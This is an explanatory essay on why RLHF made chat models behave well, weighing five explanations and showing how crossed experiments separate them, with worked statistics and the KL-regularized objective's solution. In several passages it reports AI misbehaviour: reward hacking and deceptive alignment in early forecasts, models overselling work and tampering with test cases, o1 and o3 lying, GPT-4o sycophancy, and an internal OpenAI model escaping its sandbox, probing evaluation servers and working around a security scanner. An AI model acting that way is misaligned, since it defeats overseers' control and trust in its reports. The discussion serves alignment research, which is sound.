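# Experiments that vary two causes at once to explain why RLHF worked

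## The success to be explained and five explanations of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Before that, in pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of documents. The pretrained model can continue a document but is poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives the right name but goes on to governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and related training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

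RLHF surprised some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Several writers had argued that training on human approval would teach models to exploit that approval. The resulting chat models were on the whole helpful and manageable, but people who agree on this disagree about why. The reason matters because the conditions under which RLHF worked are changing, and each explanation implies a different source of danger.

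### The three steps and the objective

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the recipe that became standard. They started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

The first step is supervised tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response. For each pair in which labellers preferred response *y_w* to response *y_l*, training lowers the loss

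$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so that a gap of 1 between two scores means a predicted 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. Only gaps matter; adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the third step. The model writes responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Leaving aside a term that Ouyang and colleagues added to preserve performance on public benchmarks, the objective is

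$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D* and *y* is a response. The model in training, called the policy, is π, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives response *y* to prompt *x*. 𝔼 is an average, in the first term over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reward model's score is *r_θ*(*x*, *y*), where θ is the reward model's weights, which stay fixed during this step. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that came out of supervised tuning. *D*_KL is the KL divergence, the average over the policy's responses of log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy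 shifts probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

As an invented example of the penalty's size, suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a thousand attempts and the trained policy gives it every time. The divergence on that prompt is log 1000, or about 6.9, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69 units of reward. If the reference model gives the response once in a billion attempts, the penalty is about 2.1. Exploiting a reward error larger than that still increases the objective. Both β and the reference model's response probabilities enter the objective through this penalty, so the section on penalty strength treats them together and derives the objective's exact solution.

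Two details of the set-up matter for the explanations below. First, Ouyang and colleagues used a bandit environment, in which each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. Training credits the reward only to tokens in that response, so the optimization horizon (the number of later steps whose reward is credited to the present action) is the length of one response. Second, the reference model is the supervised model, not the pretrained one, so part of what people credit to RLHF happened before any RL began. In the InstructGPT comparisons, labellers preferred the supervised model to GPT-3, and the RL-trained model to the supervised one.

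### What early writers expected

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a position paper, describes a chain of failures. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, and the model acquires situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is a model in training and of how people will check it. The paper predicts that, under these two conditions, models will hack rewards in ways that take the checking into account, misbehaving where the evaluator will miss it. It also predicts that models will learn to plan towards internal goals that reach well beyond the training tasks, and that some of those goals will be misaligned. A model with such goals has reason to seek power once deployed, and reason to behave well during training so that nobody corrects it, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. A version for the Effective Altruism Forum, with the same title, claims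 that artificial general intelligence would by default end up with goals undesirable to people, but acknowledges that its claims are strong and lack direct evidence.

A related argument concerns raters' mistakes. In a 2026 interview with the researcher Rohin Shah for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said that Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, two writers on AI risk, worry that inaccurate feedback accidentally teaches AI systems to deceive. If a rater ranks a false but convincing answer above a true one, training rewards the false answer, so a system could learn to deceive without being malicious at the start.

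None of these arguments gives a date or a capability level at which the failure must appear. They are about systems much more capable than GPT-3, so one can dispute whether well-behaved chatbots are evidence against the arguments.

### The success, narrowly defined

In the following sections, "success" means that chat models mostly do what their users and developers intend. Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment similarly in their work on InstructGPT, as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, and measured it mainly by labellers' preferences. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, the rate of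 fabrication fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, but measures of social bias did not significantly improve.

The reward models behind these gains predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group only 69.6% of the time, so they were wrong about a new labeller's choice about three times in ten. They could not have done much better, because labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A pessimist in 2022 could reasonably have expected worse results from training a 175-billion-parameter policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

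The success continued in later models, with qualifications. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes even the everyday version of the claim. It reports that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and declare plainly unfinished tasks finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. This complaint is compatible with the narrow definition, since it concerns long work far more than single answers, but it shows that the success declines quickly outside the setting where RLHF earned its reputation.

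Another objection accepts that RLHF succeeded but denies that this was surprising. In 2023 *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that current techniques depend on human supervision, which will fail once models are superhuman. Anyone who expected failure at that stage had no reason to expect it in a chatbot. Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argues much the same in the 80,000 Hours interview. He originally worried about the difficulty of overseeing models whose arguments people cannot follow. Current models are not like that, so he thinks their good behaviour is not much evidence about later ones.

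The dissent seems right about forecasting, and it should temper any claim that events have refuted the early literature. But it depends on an assumption about why RLHF worked. If RLHF worked on weak models because evaluators could judge the outputs, that success is little evidence about strong models. It is better evidence if RLHF worked because of concepts formed in pretraining, and stronger models form better ones.

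### Five explanations

Every learned reward has errors, and a hard enough search will find them. The weak-optimization explanation is that RLHF worked because training changed the model too little to find and exploit these errors. Lambert makes most of this argument in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, though he does not claim that it explains the whole success. He says that optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it, that reward keeps climbing in a typical run while other evaluations peak and then decline, and that the KL penalty is the main way to limit this in practice. If this explanation is right, longer RL runs or a smaller β (the weight on the KL penalty) would end the success unless the reward improved at the same pace.

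According to the prior explanation, RLHF worked because of what the model was already likely to do before feedback arrived. RL can reinforce only what the model produces. If the pretrained model often behaves well and very rarely produces harmful exploits, training will keep rewarding the good behaviour and seldom encounter the exploits. Shah relies on something like this when he discusses training data. Two or three years ago, some researchers wanted more text about AI alignment in pretraining. Now, he says, they would rather filter it out, partly to make the model less likely to learn a malicious AI persona that it could later adopt. The typical exploits of over-optimized chat models also give the explanation some support, because people write flattery and padded answers too. But Lambert gives a counterexample in an over-optimized model that endlessly repeats the word "Javascript", which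 human authors rarely do. If the prior explanation is right, the success ends when pretraining makes bad behaviour more likely, or when RL runs so long that the starting probabilities no longer matter much.

Shah is also the clearest advocate of the myopia explanation: a model rewarded for single responses has no incentive to make plans that pay off many steps later. He extends the argument to agents. He says developers will train with RL over a week or a month at most, not over a year, so the default prediction is a model that grabs reward within that span. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He finds it plausible that short-range deception would generalize to long-range deception, but doesn't expect it. The explanation depends on the optimization horizon, which can be shorter than an episode. A fifty-turn conversation still has a short horizon if training rewards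 each answer separately. If training instead assigned credit across long stretches of action, RLHF would stop working. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger treats such training as the most serious route to misalignment. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that large amounts of outcome-based RL on long-horizon tasks would prove catastrophic by selecting for misaligned agents, against 10–15% for RL that selects a bad persona and 5–10% for trouble from scaling up pretraining alone.

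Raters can usually tell a good chat answer from a bad one, and according to the evaluator-advantage explanation, this is why RLHF worked. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives the same argument as a reason to expect failure above human level. The advantage depends on the gap between evaluator and output on the particular task, so it could disappear long before models are superhuman in general, for example when a tired contractor has to read a 2,000-line program. It could also return if better tools or AI assistants strengthen the evaluator. Redwood Research reports that misbehaviour is concentrated where checking is hard, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

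The concept-reuse explanation says that pretraining had already formed concepts such as helpfulness, and feedback only had to select them. The nearest early evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of their data was English and instructions about code were very rare in it. They took this as a sign that the model had generalized the notion of "following instructions". LIMA, a 2023 paper, proposed a related but stronger claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert shares the underlying intuition, which he calls the elicitation view, but rejects the hypothesis. Base models trained with RL on mathematics learn to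 write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is much more than a change of format. He expects elicitation to remain a correct description only where post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) is light. If the concept-reuse explanation is right, the success would end where developers need a concept that human text does not contain, or where RL is heavy enough to build new dispositions.

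Concept reuse is similar to the prior explanation, but it concerns what the pretrained model represents rather than how often it behaves well. These can differ. In the example above, Llama 3.1 Base evidently had the knowledge to give the short helpful answer but did not give it. The five explanations do not exclude one another, and one cause may matter only at certain levels of another, which is the kind of interaction the next section defines.

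### Why the history cannot choose between them

It is hard to decide between the explanations by watching what happened as conditions changed, because nearly all the conditions changed at once between 2022 and 2026.

Episodes grew from single responses to long written reasoning, and then to sequences of actions lasting hours, days or even weeks. The amount of optimization also grew. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours of RL, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and Lambert describes RL's share of compute as rising ever since. Much of the reward now came from automatic checks on mathematics and code instead of a model of human preferences. The models became far more capable. Evaluators who had once read single answers now had to review records of long tasks, in which harmless-looking steps may add up to a harmful sequence.

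One failure along the way fits too many of the explanations to single one out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chat model GPT-4o validate nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. As Lambert recounts, a new reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down outweighed the main rewards, which sounds like optimization against a faulty proxy. But users in the comparison tests preferred the update, and only expert testers said it felt off, which sounds like a loss of evaluator advantage. Longer horizons do not seem necessary to explain the failure.

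The evidence from the first models trained with heavy RL is harder to interpret. Jan Leike, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that nobody could take for granted that alignment would survive the scale-up of RL. He lists warning signs from that period: Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with test cases, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. He still thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. If alignment did recover while RL kept growing, that is only weak evidence against a simple version of the weak-optimization explanation, because developers were improving their rewards and their alignment training over the same months.

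OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the fullest example, an internal model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit publicly. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and submitted publicly. On another problem, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner stopped it, it worked around the scanner, writing openly that it was doing so. OpenAI paused access to the model.

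An advocate of the myopia explanation can point to training for long tasks and the persistence that came with it. But OpenAI reports the length of the episodes, not the span over which training credited reward, so the link to the optimization horizon is a guess. An advocate of the weak-optimization explanation can say that such a model has probably had much more RL than a chatbot. Evaluator advantage fits too, because the existing evaluations missed these behaviours and controls that judged one action at a time could not detect where a sequence was leading. Concept reuse has some support as well, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, as if the models had been disposed to obey but had forgotten the instruction. Capability is a further confounder. Earlier models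 gave up on the public submission because they were less persistent and found no way out of the sandbox, so some of their apparent good conduct may have been inability.

We can learn no more about causes from the repair than from the failure. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model further, added a monitor that reads whole trajectories and can pause a session, and gave users more control. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. Any one of those changes might have been enough, but OpenAI was trying to return the model to service and had no reason to try them one at a time.

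## How varying two causes at once separates explanations

Researchers can change one thing at a time instead of making several changes together, as OpenAI did in its repair. They usually do this by ablation, which means removing one component of a system and measuring how much worse the system gets. Ablation fails if one component can substitute for another, and this might be true of the components in some of the explanations of RLHF's success. For example, a strong KL penalty could keep a model away from an exploit, but so could starting from a pretrained model that almost never produces it.

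### Main effects and interactions

The smallest crossed design has two causes with two levels each, which makes four cells. In an invented example, the outcome is the percentage of responses that hack the reward. One safeguard is a strong KL penalty, and the other is a pretrained model in which the exploit is rare.

| Invented failure rates | Exploit rare in pretrained model | Exploit common in pretrained model |
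|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | 2% | 4% |
| Weak penalty | 3% | 40% |

Write *Y*₀₀ for the failure rate with both safeguards in place, *Y*₁₀ for the rate with only the penalty weakened, *Y*₀₁ for the rate with only the pretrained model changed, and *Y*₁₁ for the rate with both safeguards gone. Weakening the penalty adds 1 point of failure when the exploit is rare and 36 points when it is common. The main effect of the penalty is the average of these two numbers, 18.5 points. The interaction is the difference between them:

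$$(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) = (40 - 4) - (3 - 2) = 35$$

Starting the calculation with the pretrained model instead of the penalty gives the same answer, (40 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 35, so the interaction can't be attributed to either cause alone.

An ablation study that starts from the protected system and removes one safeguard at a time covers only three of these cells. The researchers would see failure rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, and reasonably conclude that neither safeguard matters much. Adding the two small effects would predict a 5% failure rate with both safeguards removed, but the actual rate is 40%.

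The apparent explanation also depends on which system an experiment starts from. Suppose two other groups start from the unprotected system and each add one safeguard. One strengthens the penalty and cuts failure from 40% to 4%, and the other improves the pretrained model and cuts it from 40% to 3%. Each result would look like a nearly complete explanation of why RLHF worked. Either safeguard is enough to make failure rare, so each group would be wrong to conclude that RLHF would have failed without its own.

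Other patterns are possible with the same start and end points:

| How the causes work (invented rates, %) | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is sufficient for success | 2 | 3 | 4 | 40 | +35 |
| They are jointly necessary | 2 | 39 | 38 | 40 | −35 |
| Their effects add | 2 | 20 | 22 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the first matters | 2 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 0 |

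A historical comparison in which both causes changed together supplies only the "both present" and "both removed" columns, each of which has the same value in every row. The explanations differ only in the cells where one cause is removed. If the causes are jointly necessary, meaning that success requires both, one-at-a-time ablation does detect them, but it overstates their combined effect. The two removals add 37 and 36 points of failure, a total of 73, when there are only 38 points to explain.

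Taken strictly, the weak-optimization explanation predicts the bottom row with the penalty as the first cause, and the prior explanation predicts the same row with the two causes swapped. Real results will probably fall between the rows. Whether two effects "add" also depends on the scale of measurement, which the section on penalty strength covers.

### What an interaction costs

Two RL runs with identical settings but different random seeds can end with different failure rates. Let σ be the standard deviation of the failure rate across seeds, and *n* the number of runs in each cell. The average of one cell has variance σ²/*n*. The interaction adds and subtracts four of these averages, so its variance is 4σ²/*n* and its standard error is 2σ/√*n*. A main effect also adds and subtracts the four averages but halves the result, so its standard error is σ/√*n*.

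*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, derives its rule from this difference. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect and its error is twice as large, its ratio of effect to error is one quarter of the main effect's. Error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many runs. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. The interaction estimates that do reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

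The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the main effect, which is reasonable for a medical treatment that works slightly better in one group of patients. For a main effect *M* and an interaction *I*, the general factor is (2*M*/*I*)². In the invented example above, the penalty has a main effect of 18.5 and the interaction is 35, so the factor is about 1.1. If one safeguard makes the other completely irrelevant, the factor is exactly 1. A crossed experiment therefore needs a much larger sample when one cause only slightly modifies the other than when the causes can fully replace each other. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the total sample needed rises from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks.

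Suppose σ is 5 percentage points. With three runs in each cell, 12 in all, the standard error of the interaction is 5.8 points, which is small enough to reliably detect an interaction of 35 points but not one of 5. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so an interaction of 5 points would need 32 runs in each cell, or 128 in all. A university group can therefore hope to tell "either safeguard is enough" from "the effects add", but not to measure small departures from additivity.

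A group that extends somebody else's two-cell ablation must calculate its sample size differently, because the published effect was measured at one level of the second cause, not averaged over both. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates that if the second cause reduces the original effect by 70%, the new study needs four times as many subjects in each cell and twice as many cells, so a study of 100 subjects becomes one of 800. Even if the second cause abolishes the effect, a crossed study with cells of the original size has only 51% power where the original had 80%. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases the required sample size on whether the effect reverses, vanishes or weakens. Reversals need the smallest samples, so it is worth looking for pairs of explanations that predict one.

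These formulas all assume the same spread in every cell, which seems unlikely for reward hacking. A cell that averages 2% has little room to vary. In the unprotected cell, some runs may learn the exploit and others may not, so failure rates could cluster near 0% and near 100%. If so, researchers should run extra seeds in that cell and report each result, because an average of, say, 40% would not be close to any of them.

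### What can spoil the comparison

A researcher can set β, the length of training or the size of the reward model, but one setting may change several of the causes that the explanations are about, such as optimization strength. For example, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold standard and trained policies of 770 million parameters against a proxy of the same size. As training continued and the policy's responses drifted away from the data the proxy had learned from, the proxy's judgments matched the gold standard's less and less often. So longer training, which a researcher might choose to strengthen optimization, also weakened the evaluator. A rise in reward hacking over such a run would fit the weak-optimization and evaluator-advantage explanations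 equally well.

The remedy is a manipulation check, which separately measures whether a setting changed the intended cause without changing the others. For RLHF this could mean recording the KL divergence at the end of each run, sampling the pretrained model to see how often it produces the exploit before RL, and testing the evaluator on the policy's current responses. These checks matter more for interactions than for main effects. One reader of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* comments that experimenters rarely verify how far their subjects complied with a treatment, and that such errors compound when two factors combine. If each of two settings achieves only 80% of the intended change, and effects shrink in proportion, the main effects fall to 80% of their size but the interaction falls to 64%. Detecting the interaction then takes about 2.4 times as many runs.

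Some pairs of causes cannot be crossed because one is computed from the other. Suppose a group wants to vary how rare an exploit is in the reference model and, separately, how much KL divergence the policy needs to produce it every time. For an exploit with probability *p*, that divergence is −log *p*, so it depends only on the exploit's rarity. No run can combine a very rare exploit with a small divergence, or a common exploit with a large one, so two of the four cells are empty and extra seeds will not fill them. The group should instead cross things it can set independently, such as β and the pretraining text. The same problem arises with the gap between a judge and the policy it judges, as discussed in the section on evaluator strength.

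Even a well-made experiment may not refute the explanation it seems to refute. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physics has no crucial experiments, Francis Bacon's term for single experiments that would decide between rival theories. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the combination is false, but not which part. Duhem's example was Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which physicists had taken to refute the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem replied that the finding contradicted a whole system of optics, and that a determined defender could have kept the particles and changed something else. Refuting the particle theory also would not prove that light is a wave, since nobody had shown that those were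 the only possibilities.

Suppose a group weakens the KL penalty in RLHF and reward hacking does not increase. The weak-optimization explanation may be wrong, but it is also possible that the learning rate was too low for the policy to move, that the reward model had no errors the policy could reach, or that the gold reward failed to detect the hacking. Measuring the KL divergence shows whether the policy moved. The cell with both safeguards removed serves as a control for the other two possibilities. If hacking appears there under the same reward model and gold reward, then the reward model had exploitable errors and the gold reward could detect the hacking.

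Tang and colleagues encountered Duhem's problem in practice. According to the theory behind their training method, a policy trained on a fixed set of responses should improve on the policy that generated them. But when they trained on responses from very good policies, the result was only slightly better than the supervised model and far worse than the policies that had generated the data. They kept the theory and conjectured that an auxiliary assumption had failed, namely that the policy generating the data gives every possible response some probability. This may well be right, but the conjecture needs its own test, such as widening the range of responses in the data and checking whether the predicted improvement appears.

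### A worked case: why online training beats offline training

The best example of how to eliminate explanations comes from the narrower question of why online RLHF methods usually give better results than offline ones. Offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) have no separate reward model. They train the policy on a fixed set of response pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Online methods train a reward model on the same pairs and use it to judge new responses from the policy. It is not obvious why this works better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods lead to the same policy if optimization is exact and the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards. The reward model also cannot add information about human preferences, because it learned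 them from the same pairs.

Swamy and colleagues first made offline and online training as similar as they could, using the same starting checkpoint, preference data, loss function and hyperparameters. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize forum posts. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with ones written by people. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, reports these win rates for the 1.4-billion-parameter model: 49.7% after offline training, 52.2% after a second offline pass, 56.1% after online training with as many steps as the single pass, and 59.3% when online training followed offline. The choice of GPT-4o as judge does not seem to explain the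 gain, because the extra online round also improved the training objective, which is computed without a judge.

One possible explanation is that online training covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by saving every pair that an online run generated and training an offline policy on the same pairs in random order. As a control, they confirmed that training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Shuffling removed most of the benefit on three of four datasets, and on the fourth the offline policy came close to matching the online one. They took this as a sign that sampling from the current policy matters in itself.

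Swamy and colleagues reject that conclusion by argument, without testing it. They argue that the new samples contain no new preferences, because a reward model trained on the old data labels them. Redundant samples might still help a real, imperfect training run. But their online method samples only once, from the starting policy, and still does better, which counts against the strongest form of Tang's view. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also cites earlier work in which collecting new pairs at intervals gave much stronger results than standard offline DPO. At least part of the gain therefore doesn't seem to require constantly updated samples.

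Another possibility is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but deny that it explains everything. Their best evidence is that others had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap. They also point out that both of their methods used the same regularizer, but this is weak evidence because the hypothesis is that the same regularizer works less well on fixed data.

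Extra samples might make the optimization easier even though they are redundant, as extra digits make a Sudoku easier. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the data for online training by adding posts from another dataset, labeled by the same reward model. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for a model twice the size. With 600 evaluation posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the result rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

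The evidence is less clear against another hypothesis, that reward models gain more than policies do from diverse data. If it were true, narrower data should shrink online training's advantage. Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the supervised model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Adding an online round to offline training still raised the win rate by 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 on the original data, and they counted this against the hypothesis. But the lead of purely online over purely offline training fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, as the hypothesis predicts. They regard that fall as unsurprising, because purely online training now relabels the same kind of summaries with a less reliable judge. This explanation is plausible, but whether the experiment rules out the hypothesis depends on which comparison one trusts.

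Swamy and colleagues did not eliminate the hypothesis that reward models generalize better than policies to unfamiliar responses, but they add that it leaves the reason for the better generalization unexplained. The usual comparison changes two things at once. The reward implied by a DPO policy is a sum over individual tokens and includes a reference model, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole response and has no reference. So they added an intermediate model that sums over tokens but has no reference. On held-out preference pairs, the likelihood rose from 0.526 for DPO to 0.567 for the intermediate model and 0.593 for the ordinary one, which suggests that both differences matter. These models fill three cells of a two-by-two design. The fourth, a whole-response model with a reference, is missing, so the results can't show whether the two differences interact.

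The experiments did not rule out the researchers' own explanation, which is based on the generation-verification gap. On many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. A simple reward model can then be learned from limited data, and RL has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple reward. To check that ordinary summaries have this gap, the researchers showed that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as a large one.

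The explanation predicts that online training will lose its advantage on tasks without the gap, and the researchers built two. In one, the summaries were two words long, which makes writing them nearly as simple as judging them. Setting the results beside the earlier ones shows that this is a crossed experiment, with the task as one cause and the training method as the other:

| Win rate, 1.4-billion-parameter model | Offline only | Offline, then online | Gain |
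|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, human labels | 49.7% | 59.3% | 9.6 |
| Ordinary summaries, GPT-4o labels | 56.8% | 65.2% | 8.4 |
| Two-word summaries, GPT-4o labels | 21.9% | 23.2% | 1.3 |

The interaction is 8.3 points compared with the human-labelled summaries and 7.1 compared with those labelled by GPT-4o, so the change of labeller cannot account for most of it. The tasks still differ in other ways, because GPT-4o also wrote the two-word training pairs and the policies started from a much lower win rate.

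For the other task, the researchers kept the summaries long and made judging them harder. They replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary hidden from the model. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. An online round left the score practically unchanged, at 0.352 against 0.354, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358, so there was still room to improve. Both manipulations close the gap between the difficulty of writing a summary and the difficulty of judging one, the first by making writing easier and the second by making judging harder. An accident of one is unlikely to recur in the other, so the two together are more persuasive than either alone.

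Surviving these experiments does not prove the explanation. It also implies that online training's advantage should vanish with unlimited data, yet Swamy and colleagues found a steady lead of 10 to 12 points as they varied the size of the dataset. They conclude that the available data fall far short of what would be needed to learn the policy directly. This is Duhem's problem again, because an assumption about the data protects the favoured hypothesis from a result that seems to count against it.

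In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute one step of the argument, the claim that DPO's implied reward is less accurate because it must learn something as complex as generation. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implied reward identified 99.3% of test cases correctly, slightly more than an ordinary reward model, although the underlying policy could not produce any correct cycles. They attribute the implied reward's usual weakness to its reliance on the particular words of a response. Their result concerns the accuracy of reward models, so it does not invalidate the two-word and ROUGE-L experiments, but those experiments may now need a different explanation of why the gap matters.

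Model size may be another cause to vary alongside the training method. Tang and colleagues found that larger policies did not remove online training's advantage. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that check computer code, reports that the advantage shrinks from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion, on a test in which the model picks the best of several candidates. Testing only the smaller size would have overstated the advantage at the larger size more than threefold. The study compares DPO with GRPO, an online method that uses a different algorithm, so some of the difference at each size may come from the algorithm rather than the source of the data.

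## Penalty strength against the pretrained model

The first table in the last section used invented failure rates, but it varied two real causes, the strength of the KL penalty and the rarity of an exploit in the pretrained model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution that includes both causes and shows how they combine.

### The exact solution

Fix one prompt and write π(*y*) for the probability of response *y*. The objective from the first section becomes

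$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the constraint into an extra term, λ(Σπ(*y*) − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero gives

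$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

so log π(*y*) equals log π_ref(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The optimal policy π\* gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that there is no other optimum. For any policy π, the objective equals β log *Z* − β*D*_KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only if π and π\* are identical, so every other policy scores lower.

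Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". A large β leaves π\* close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. The formula has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the reference model as the prior, and this is the theoretical basis of the prior explanation. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accordingly count RL with a KL penalty as one way to condition a pretrained model, which means sampling from the part of its distribution that meets some requirement. They are unsure, though, whether this is the best way to understand models after RLHF.

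Because the reference model is the supervised model, a change in pretraining matters only if it survives supervised tuning.

### Adding on one scale and interacting on another

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *q* be the reference model's success rate and *p* the optimal policy's. Right answers start with total probability *q*, which the formula multiplies by exp(1/β), and wrong answers keep their weight of 1 − *q*. The normalizer is then *Z* = 1 − *q* + *q* exp(1/β), a special case of a derivation in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that also covers several attempts at each prompt. Dividing the weight of right answers by the weight of wrong ones and taking logarithms gives

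$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \log \frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The quantity on the left is the log-odds of success. The starting model contributes one term and the penalty contributes the other, and neither term depends on the other cause. With β = 0.5, training adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4, whatever the starting point. In percentages the results look quite different:

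| Success rate | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 6.9% | 76.0% |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.99% |

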